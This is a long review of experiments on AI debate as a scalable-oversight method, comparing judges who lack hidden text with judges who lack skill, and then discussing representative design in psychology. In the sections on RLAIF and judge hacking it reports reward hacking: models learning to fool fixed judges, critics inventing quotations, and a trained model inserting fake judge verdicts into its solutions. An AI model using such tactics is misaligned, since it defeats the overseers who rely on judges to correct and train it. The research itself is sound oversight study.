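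This is a good objection to the claim that all limits are shortages of information, but it helps the critics of hidden-text experiments less than it may seem. The person who is told the five variables can run the calculation and confirm the result. Their difficulty was finding the variables, and a debater who points to the right ones removes it, much as a verified quote removes a lack of access. A judge who doesn't know what R² measures would still have to trust the debater about what the same table and variables prove.

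## Whether results hold when the judge lacks skill instead of text

If hiding a text from judges fairly represents an ability gap, debate should also help judges who see everything but are less able than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2024, using the same protocols under both conditions. Later experiments hid no text from the judge and used much stronger models.

### Nine tasks, three with a hidden article

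Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave every question two possible answers. In three datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a modified version of GPQA (very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics). Five other datasets had no article, so the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered school mathematics, formal logic, general exam subjects, common misconceptions and the original GPQA questions. The ninth dataset combined text with images.

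Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, did all the arguing in the main experiment, and four models acted as judges. The table compares debate with direct answering.

| Judge | Debate with a hidden article | Debate with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better than direct answering | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
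| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate helped every judge except the weakest when the article was hidden from them, but when nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 seemed to benefit. That evidence is weak, because the p-value of 0.037 comes from one of four comparisons. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap between judge and debaters. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, and conclude that debate gave them a small benefit or none. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

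Debate beat consultancy both with and without a hidden article. It never beat giving the judge the article, which was the best option for all four judges.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge models were at a disadvantage in debates because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. That may be true, but three of the same judges benefited from debate when an article was hidden from them, so a lack of training in judging can't fully explain why debate helped less when there was no hidden article.

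The judges' mistakes also seem to have been different. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer even though nothing was hidden from it. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opposing argument. Khan and colleagues, whose judges couldn't see the story, found faulty logic in only 2% of the debates their judges got wrong. But the logic debates were about artificial puzzles, and the pattern didn't hold for the 12 debates about common misconceptions, where half of the mistakes came from ambiguous questions and only one from faulty logic.

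### The same science questions with and without an explanation

Most of the tasks with an article use different questions from the tasks without one, so the questions could account for some of the difference. GPQA is the exception. In the original version, nobody has extra material. In the modified version, GPQA-Extractive, the debaters receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer and can quote verified passages from it. These two versions are the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, but Kenton and colleagues show results for individual datasets only in charts, without giving the numbers, and they test significance only for groups of tasks.

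Exact figures would still be hard to interpret. The judge sees the same question and the same two answers in both versions, but the debaters know more in the version with the explanation. If debate helped more in that version, it could be because verified quotes make judging easier or because debaters argue better with the solution in front of them. The second possibility is serious because, when Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA, they found informally that GPT-4 didn't know enough science to build a persuasive case.

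A better comparison would give the debaters the explanation in both versions but let them quote from it in only one. The debaters would know the same amount each time, but in one version the judge would have to assess the science without verified quotes.

### Khan's attempts without a story

Khan and colleagues also tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge before they settled on QuALITY. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, and compared its accuracy with the best result from several ways of asking it directly. Debate was more accurate on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions.

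As in Kenton's experiment with Gemini Pro 1.5, the judge and debaters in these tests were equally able. Khan and colleagues also tested a real ability gap, with GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. Khan and colleagues suspected that the judge was the reason.

These tests were preliminary, and the paper reports them briefly in an appendix. Their results are consistent with Kenton's from 2024, where the large gains over direct answering came from experiments that hid a text from the judge.

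### Stronger models on code, logic and mathematics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* revisits this question with models from 2025 and 2026. A weaker model judges whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle is correct. The paper's debate setup adds a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that can agree or disagree with the solution, while its consultancy setup has no critic.

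The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge who accepts nearly everything. For each class of answer (correct or wrong),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, and R is the share of answers in that class that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, for example, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

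Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The 14-point gain on programming problems fell to 7 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In the pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often.

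*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, added three pairs on mathematics. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for all eight pairs, including scores for a judge who sees the solution but no arguments about it.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
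| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

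Elasky and colleagues count five successes among the eight pairs because they compare debate with consultancy. Compared with a judge who sees only the solution, debate has a large advantage in just three pairs, all on code or logic. In mathematics, its advantage is 5 points in one pair, and it does no better or worse in the other two.

A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 could favour debate even if the judges learned nothing from it, because a balanced mix of verdicts raises the score. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that such differences in balance would account for only about one point of the gain on the programming problems where debate helped. Debate also improved ordinary accuracy in all five pairs, but by less (2.5 to 10.9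 percentage points).

### When a critic helps

The size of the skill gap between the stronger model and the judge doesn't explain when debate helped in these results. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% and its judge 65%, and debate helped. The gap was almost the same for gpt-oss, which solved 68% while its judge solved 59%, but debate did not help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes instead that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than trusting them. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than a judge who saw only the solution. In the three where it worked, the critic was better, and judges who saw its argument scored within three points of the critic.

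The researchers reviewed transcripts to measure how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some of their own checking of the critic's claims. In the three successful pairs, they had done so in at least 91% of debates. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

In an earlier version of their post, Elasky and colleagues describe a case of each kind. One programming problem was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose branches had a given total size. The proposed program was too lenient in testing whether that total was possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with n points must have a total of at least 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, saw that a tree with three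 points can't have a total of 3, and rejected the program.

In the other case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks, but its row for zero described a special rule that the program didn't contain. The judge then confidently rejected the objection. It didn't have to search for the mistake, because the critic had pointed to it, but it still failed to recognise it.

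Five pairs of models are too few to establish these conditions as a rule, and the researchers call them a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the data can't show whether one matters more. Model capability and task difficulty could also explain some of the pattern, because the successful pairs were the most capable models in the experiment and the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems.

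The evidence that judges check the critic is also weaker than it looks, because these rates cover only correct verdicts and leave out the cases in which a critic misled the judge. In the follow-up post, the successful judge on the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B, had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judges are probably mostly "rubber stamping" a critic who is better than they are.

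If so, this form of debate is only as reliable as the critic. The critic in these experiments could agree or disagree and wasn't told to mislead anyone. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also thought this wasn't really adversarial debate. The objection seems fair if the purpose is to supervise an AI that might lie, because a judge who follows an honest critic without checking would presumably follow a dishonest one too.

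### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The most common result, both with and without hidden text, is that debate outperforms consultancy. But this may be due more to how consultancy was set up than to debate itself. In Kenton's main experiment and in Khan's, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the accuracy of any judge who tends to believe the consultant.

The earlier formula for a judge's accuracy, with h for the share of correct answers accepted and f for the share of wrong ones, assumed an even split. If the AI argues for the correct answer in a share c of cases, then

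accuracy = c × h + (1 − c)(1 − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones under consultancy, but 88% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones under debate. If the AI is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 55% under consultancy and about 67% under debate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy is 87% under consultancy and about 84% under debate. The judge's acceptance rates are the same in both scenarios, but consultancy overtakes debate once the AI is right more than about 81% of the time.

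Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they looked only at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Debate and consultancy were then about equally accurate when nothing was hidden, and consultancy was more accurate when an article was hidden. Judges in debates were still much better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Someone who uses the verdicts to train an AI may care more about the wrong answers, since approving them teaches the AI to repeat its mistakes.

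The forced falsehoods therefore explain much of Kenton's result, but they can't explain the later gains on code, logic and mathematics, because the consultant there always defended its own solution and debate still won in five of the eight pairs. Giving the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems didn't close the gap with debate, so the extra computation didn't explain debate's advantage there.

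An honest consultant can also be a weak baseline because its defence can make judges less accurate. In all three mathematics pairs, judges scored 7 to 11 points lower after reading the consultant's defence than when they saw only its solution. Elasky and colleagues found that the defence persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but only brought the judge back to the accuracy it had reached without any arguments. A developer in that position would get the same accuracy for less money by leaving out the debate.

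### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate also depends partly on hiding text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues had five versions of the debaters argue against one another and rated them by how often they won. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate when they heard from higher-rated debaters. With nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy differed little between them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can't see the article has to rely more on what the debaters say. The truth was still easier to defend, with or without an article, since debaters won more often when they had the correct answer.

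In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models as debaters and as judges using Elo, a chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. More capable models were better judges, but not much better at defeating a judge as debaters. From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% chance that a model could successfully oversee, through debate, one rated 400 points higher in general ability, with models of intermediate ability in between if that improved the odds. For the three other oversight games they tested, the estimates were between 9% and 14%.

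The estimate for debate comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions have no passage to hide, so the objection to hidden text doesn't apply. But TruthfulQA was the only one of Khan's ten benchmarks on which debate had helped, and it may be unusually favourable to debate. A more capable judge also knows more of the answers before the debate begins. The Elo scores don't separate that knowledge from what the judge learns from the debaters, so we can't conclude from them that debate makes oversight more likely to succeed.

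Engels and colleagues saw a similar trend on QuALITY and on a set of logic questions, but hardly any on BoolQ. They based their method on Kenton's, which hides the articles in QuALITY and BoolQ. If they hid them too, better judges outperformed weaker ones in one task with hidden text but hardly at all in the other, and also in two tasks with no text to hide. That would mean hiding the text doesn't produce the trend.

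### Which results carry over

Debate has mostly continued to outperform consultancy when the judge lacks skill instead of text. With no text hidden, debate did better on average in Kenton's main experiment and in most of the pairs tested in 2026, and it didn't do significantly worse in any of those pairs. The main exception is Kenton's analysis of AIs that choose their own side, where the two protocols were about equally accurate.

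The evidence from human judges is weaker but points the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final scores differ by only 9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people per condition. Both scores are also close to the 50% that people would get by guessing.

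The advantage over a judge working alone has held up less well. It was large and fairly consistent in the hidden-text experiments with AI debaters. Without hidden text, it ranges from a gain of 19 points of macro-F1 for Gemini 3 Flash to a loss of 5 points for Qwen3-4B. In the same paper, results varied similarly among model judges that were not told beforehand what to believe. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. From the hidden-text results alone, a researcher would have expected a gain in both cases.

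The two conditions for a useful critic may explain why. Hiding the text practically guarantees that the debater is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, because only the debater has read the story. Software that verifies quotes also does some of the judge's checking. In a real ability gap, the critic may be no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge has to check the critic's claims without such software.

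## Whether other ways of weakening a judge resemble real weakness

Instead of hiding a text from judges, researchers can limit their time, ban written reasoning, or use lay people or smaller models as judges. These judges can still see the text, which seems closer to a real ability gap, but they may do badly for different reasons than a judge facing such a gap would. Checking whether a handicap resembles real weakness requires looking at the mistakes judges make under it and at what helps them.

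### Five minutes with a story

Bowman and colleagues tested two handicaps with the same chatbot, using four-option questions. People answering questions about stories had five minutes per question, while those answering exam questions had no such limit but lacked the relevant knowledge.

| | Exam questions, no time limit | Story questions, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
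| Accuracy, chatbot asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy, person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence, person alone | 54% | 38% |
| Confidence, person with chatbot | 80% | 75% |

The accuracy figures are similar, but participants used the chatbot differently in the two tasks. Story readers asked it for a quotation containing the answer, or searched the story for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun", and read that part. They found it less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as what the story's message was. People answering exam questions had no text to check its answers against, so they cross-examined it, for example by clearing its memory and asking about each option separately. They cross-examined it twice per question on average, whereas story readers hardly ever did.

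A reader with five minutes mostly struggles to find the relevant information in time. The researchers excluded one reader for scoring 89% alone, and they suspected that this person read unusually fast. Fast reading helps with a time limit, but it wouldn't help someone follow a proof they don't understand.

The two groups also differed in calibration error, the gap between people's stated confidence and their actual accuracy. With the chatbot, it fell from 17 to 7 points for story readers but rose from 6 to 12 for people answering exam questions. We would expect this if story readers could check the chatbot's claims and the others more often had to trust it. The evidence is thin, with four people per group and 100 questions per condition, but the two groups seem to have had different problems even though their accuracy was almost the same.

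### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the conversations and cast doubt on how much evaluating participants did on the exam questions. This weakens the case for treating those questions as the better model of an ability gap, which rests on the participants' real lack of knowledge. Those who answered an exam question correctly had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The timed story questions showed no such pattern.

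The paper suggests that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. The analysis was exploratory, and question difficulty could also explain the results. Hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if people evaluated every reply carefully.

A rough calculation shows that deference could nevertheless explain the whole gain. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is then k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 57.2% implies that k is about 0.43. If they accept the chatbot's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, their accuracy with the chatbot is

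0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants actually scored 75.4%, which people who never caught a mistake by the chatbot could have matched. But the assumption about the chatbot is generous, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for it too. The participants may well have done some useful questioning. For the timed stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, which is consistent with readers checking the text.

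Deferring in this way helps only while people have knowledge that the model lacks, and that advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows. An experiment can therefore use judges with a real knowledge gap and still give a misleadingly good result, because what the judges do know happens to fill the model's gaps.

*Confirmation bias* then used questions that people were expected to know little about. Each of the 192 participants got four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked but couldn't search the web. For every participant, the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four questions.

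People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its direct answer. Half also read an argument for each option, which resembles a one-round debate. That half scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

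The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. So these judges succeeded partly because the model was weak. Looking for contradictions makes sense with an inconsistent model, but it would work poorly against a wrong or deceptive AI that told a consistent story.

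### Removing the limits on time and tools

A second study in *Confirmation bias* let people search the web and gave them about 20 minutes per question. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions on much the same subjects. The answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up.

Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so again neither group did better than someone who always accepted the AI's answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may explain why the list didn't help. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%, though two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

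A ban on searching probably makes people look much weaker than a real overseer would be, judging by the gap between the ten people's score and the earlier study's. Participants in that study, who couldn't use the web, scored 55% before consulting the model. The comparison is loose because the two groups saw different questions and the researchers recruited them differently.

Extra time almost completely removes the handicap for readers of the QuALITY stories, who reach about 93.5% when nobody limits their time. But when the freelancers used their extra time for research, they became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The research still helped somewhat, since their confidence moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right. The researchers suspect that people who found support for any part of an answer trusted its conclusion more. Offering later participants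 a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this.

A time limit therefore leaves out an important feature of inexpert judgement, which is that a non-expert may use extra time to collect reasons to believe a mistake. A reader who is only hurried usually knows that they have missed something and would do better with more time.

### Judges that can't reason in writing

Researchers can weaken a model judge by making it answer without first working through the problem in writing. In Kenton's 2024 experiments, judges that reasoned in writing were no more accurate than those that didn't. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that preventing this reasoning mattered a great deal during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns to produce whatever an AI judge rewards.

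In the experiment, a model solved competition-style mathematics problems and a judge decided whether its final answer was right. The judge had no answer key and never changed, so the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. A longer version let the solver reply to the critic.

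The judge in the main experiment was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could reason at length and solved about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Without a critic, the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

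Kenton and colleagues then barred the same judge from step-by-step reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than the unrestricted one. Criticism slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the author reply to the criticism slowed it further. With both criticism and replies, the model became almost as accurate as it had with the unrestricted judge and criticism alone. In preliminary tests with the unrestricted judge, adding replies had not helped.

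The handicap changed which protocol was best. A researcher who had tested only the restricted judge would have recommended an extra round that the unrestricted judge didn't need, perhaps because the unrestricted judge was already doing well.

The two judges also fell for different tactics. Against the unrestricted judge, the critic mostly pointed to steps the solution had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, and the judge worked through the mathematics. Against the restricted judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solution's author had misread the question, and writing in bold and capitals. A lay person with no mathematics could expose an invented quotation by rereading the solution, but might well miss a subtle error in the algebra. Here the restricted judge behaved more like a careless reader than an unskilled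 one. When the author could reply, the restricted judge paid attention to mathematical details again.

With the reply, the restricted judge's reliability declined at about the same rate as the unrestricted judge's did with criticism alone, but from a lower starting point. This comparison can't show whether restricting reasoning imitates a smaller model, because the restricted judge was the smaller model. A direct test would restrict a larger model's reasoning until it was as accurate as the smaller one, then check whether the same arguments fooled both.

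Even the unrestricted judge was an odd substitute for a person. When the judge had no critic to help it, the model being trained learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. A human marker is unlikely to mistake a line in a student's work for their own verdict. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a person overseeing a far more capable AI may fail in quite different ways. They also note that developers may use older models to judge newer ones, in which case a smaller model would be the kind of judge actually used and not a stand-in for a person.

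The unrestricted judge had one weakness that resembles a lack of skill. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The same model could learn to classify solutions accurately, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent, and more information would not fix a judge's resistance to correct arguments.

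### Whether the size of the gap matters

Researchers often describe an oversight problem by how far the judge is behind the AI. Engels and colleagues, for example, predicted success from the difference between two ratings. If only the size of that gap matters, any handicap that produces the right gap might substitute for real weakness. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by pairing different judges with different models in training, so that some pairs had similar gaps but different judges.

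The models in training had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. They solved school mathematics problems, and each learned from the approval of a fixed judge that couldn't see the correct answer. As in the previous experiment, the models learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Training raised the judges' approval wherever Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems didn't rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge.

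Wang measured each judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect judge has 1. The depth of fooling was

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts before training and F is the share it accepts later. One judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 27% of the smaller model's wrong solutions to accepting 86%, which gives an h of about 0.8.

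Judges with a higher AUC at the start ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang also calculated the gap between judge and model by subtracting the log-odds of the model's accuracy from the log-odds of the judge's AUC. The rank correlation between this gap and how deeply judges were fooled was −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34, so there may be no relationship.

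Wang had also planned two comparisons in which the less skilled judge had the larger lead over its model. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters.

| Comparison | Model | Judge | Judge's lead | Training steps until h reached 0.5 | Later h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

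The size of a judge's lead didn't determine how soon it was fooled. In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner and more completely. The judge's own size didn't explain the results alone either. Larger judges were harder to fool within a family of models, but three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families reached depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same model.

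One of the mistakes was on a problem that asked how many pictures three children had drawn in total. The solution correctly found that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted this answer, even though it had all the information it needed and only had to add three numbers. However, all of Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without any reasoning, the same handicap that Kenton's restricted judge had, so the results may not hold for judges that can work through a solution.

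The experiment has other limits. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's AUC from the effect of the gap, which is partly calculated from that AUC. The models were tiny by current standards. More seriously, only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved about as many problems as that model (58.5% against 61%). Wang's results therefore provide very little evidence about judges well behind the AI, the case that matters most for oversight.

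Still, they agree with the finding on code and logic problems that the skill gap between judge and debater didn't predict when debate would help. Two judges can be equally far behind an AI, yet one can be much easier for it to fool. A realistic stand-in should probably match the real judge both in how far it is behind the AI and in how well it can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

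### Lay people and the models that replace them

Studies that recruit lay people use real human judges instead of simulated ones, but how weak those judges are still depends on the questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* collected 507 human judgements under five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten technologies. One question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them.

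The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one of the five conditions, in which each person judged a debate alone and then answered the question that had been debated. Part of that rise may come from the low starting point, because people who merely guessed again would also have moved towards 50%. When participants answered a related question after the debate, 58.4% were right, which wasn't significantly better than chance. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy.

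These judges mainly lacked facts, so they resembled readers without the story more than people who can't follow a proof. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them.

Model judges answered the same questions, and the table shows their accuracy when nobody had told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
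| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. Two other small open models also became less accurate, but not significantly. The models are poor substitutes for lay people because they knew most of the answers before any debate, even though they were weaker than the debater on general benchmarks. Across all conditions, people were right about 48% of the time before debate, while the models averaged almost 80%.

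The researchers tried to make the models more like people by instructing them to hold a true or false belief about each technology, but this created another artificial weakness. When told to believe something false, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. Scores that far below 50% suggest the models were playing a part, which is also a problem when people imitate an impairment. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

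Debate also improved accuracy more in groups of people than in groups of models. When the researchers combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them instructed to hold false beliefs, accuracy went from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could easily be chance. Seven copies gained no more than three did, probably because copies of one model share many of their mistakes. In panels of seven that mixed models, discussion did improve accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

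### When the wording sways the judge

People can also misjudge an argument because of how it sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one side used a technique intended to exploit a bias: technical jargon, logical fallacies, greater length, or an early claim that might anchor the judge's opinion. The side using it accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

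The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used a technique. Those who did chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%).

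Limiting a judge's information doesn't produce this kind of error. A perfect reasoner who hadn't read the story might be unsure who was guilty, but wouldn't favour a suspect's accuser for using legal jargon. Experiments that hide a text from human judges will still include such errors, because the judges are human. An experiment is more likely to miss them when a model replaces the human judge, since the model may have different biases. Models and people seem to share some biases. In early runs of the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that critics without a word limit won almost every debate by writing at length.

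Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges towards the intended side and none the other way. Techniques chosen less selectively might have less effect than the estimated 8.6 points, and the study can't show how people respond to rhetoric that sways none of the models. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so some of their influence may have been legitimate.

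The participants hadn't read the detective stories either, so they couldn't check whether a confident accusation left out an inconvenient fact. Hiding the stories may have made the rhetoric more effective, but there was no comparison group that could read them. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

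The study also reports that judges were more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could be because the two stories where it spoke first were easier to solve, rather than because judges favoured the first speaker.

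## Which differences between laboratory and field have changed results

Experiments that change one feature at a time, such as the people, the place or the task, come closer to explaining why one laboratory result held up in the field and another didn't. A correlation across many studies doesn't explain that difference.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that the situations in an experiment, like its participants, should represent those its conclusion is about. He accused psychologists of a double standard because they scrutinised each other's choice of participants but generalised freely from whatever tasks they had set. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how he tried to follow his own rule when studying how well people judge size. An experimenter followed a student for four weeks,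 stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, which produced 180 situations from her ordinary life.

Brunswik also objected to experiments that vary several features independently, because in ordinary life those features often go together. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) applies his rule to economics and attributes some notable experimental failures in psychology to unrepresentative situations.

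### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

Research on overconfidence provides the clearest evidence for the rule. Psychologists asked people questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people, then asked how sure they were of their answers. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time. Many researchers took this as evidence of a flaw in human reasoning.

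In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting suggested that people look overconfident in experiments because of how the questions are chosen. Suppose someone knows only that cities with very busy airports tend to be larger. Among the 50 largest American cities, this rule of thumb picks the larger city 60% of the time. A person who relies on it and reports 60% confidence will be well calibrated on pairs of cities drawn at random. But the rule fails for Atlanta and Baltimore, because Atlanta had the busier airport and Baltimore had more people. If an experimenter picks many pairs like that one, the same person will look overconfident.

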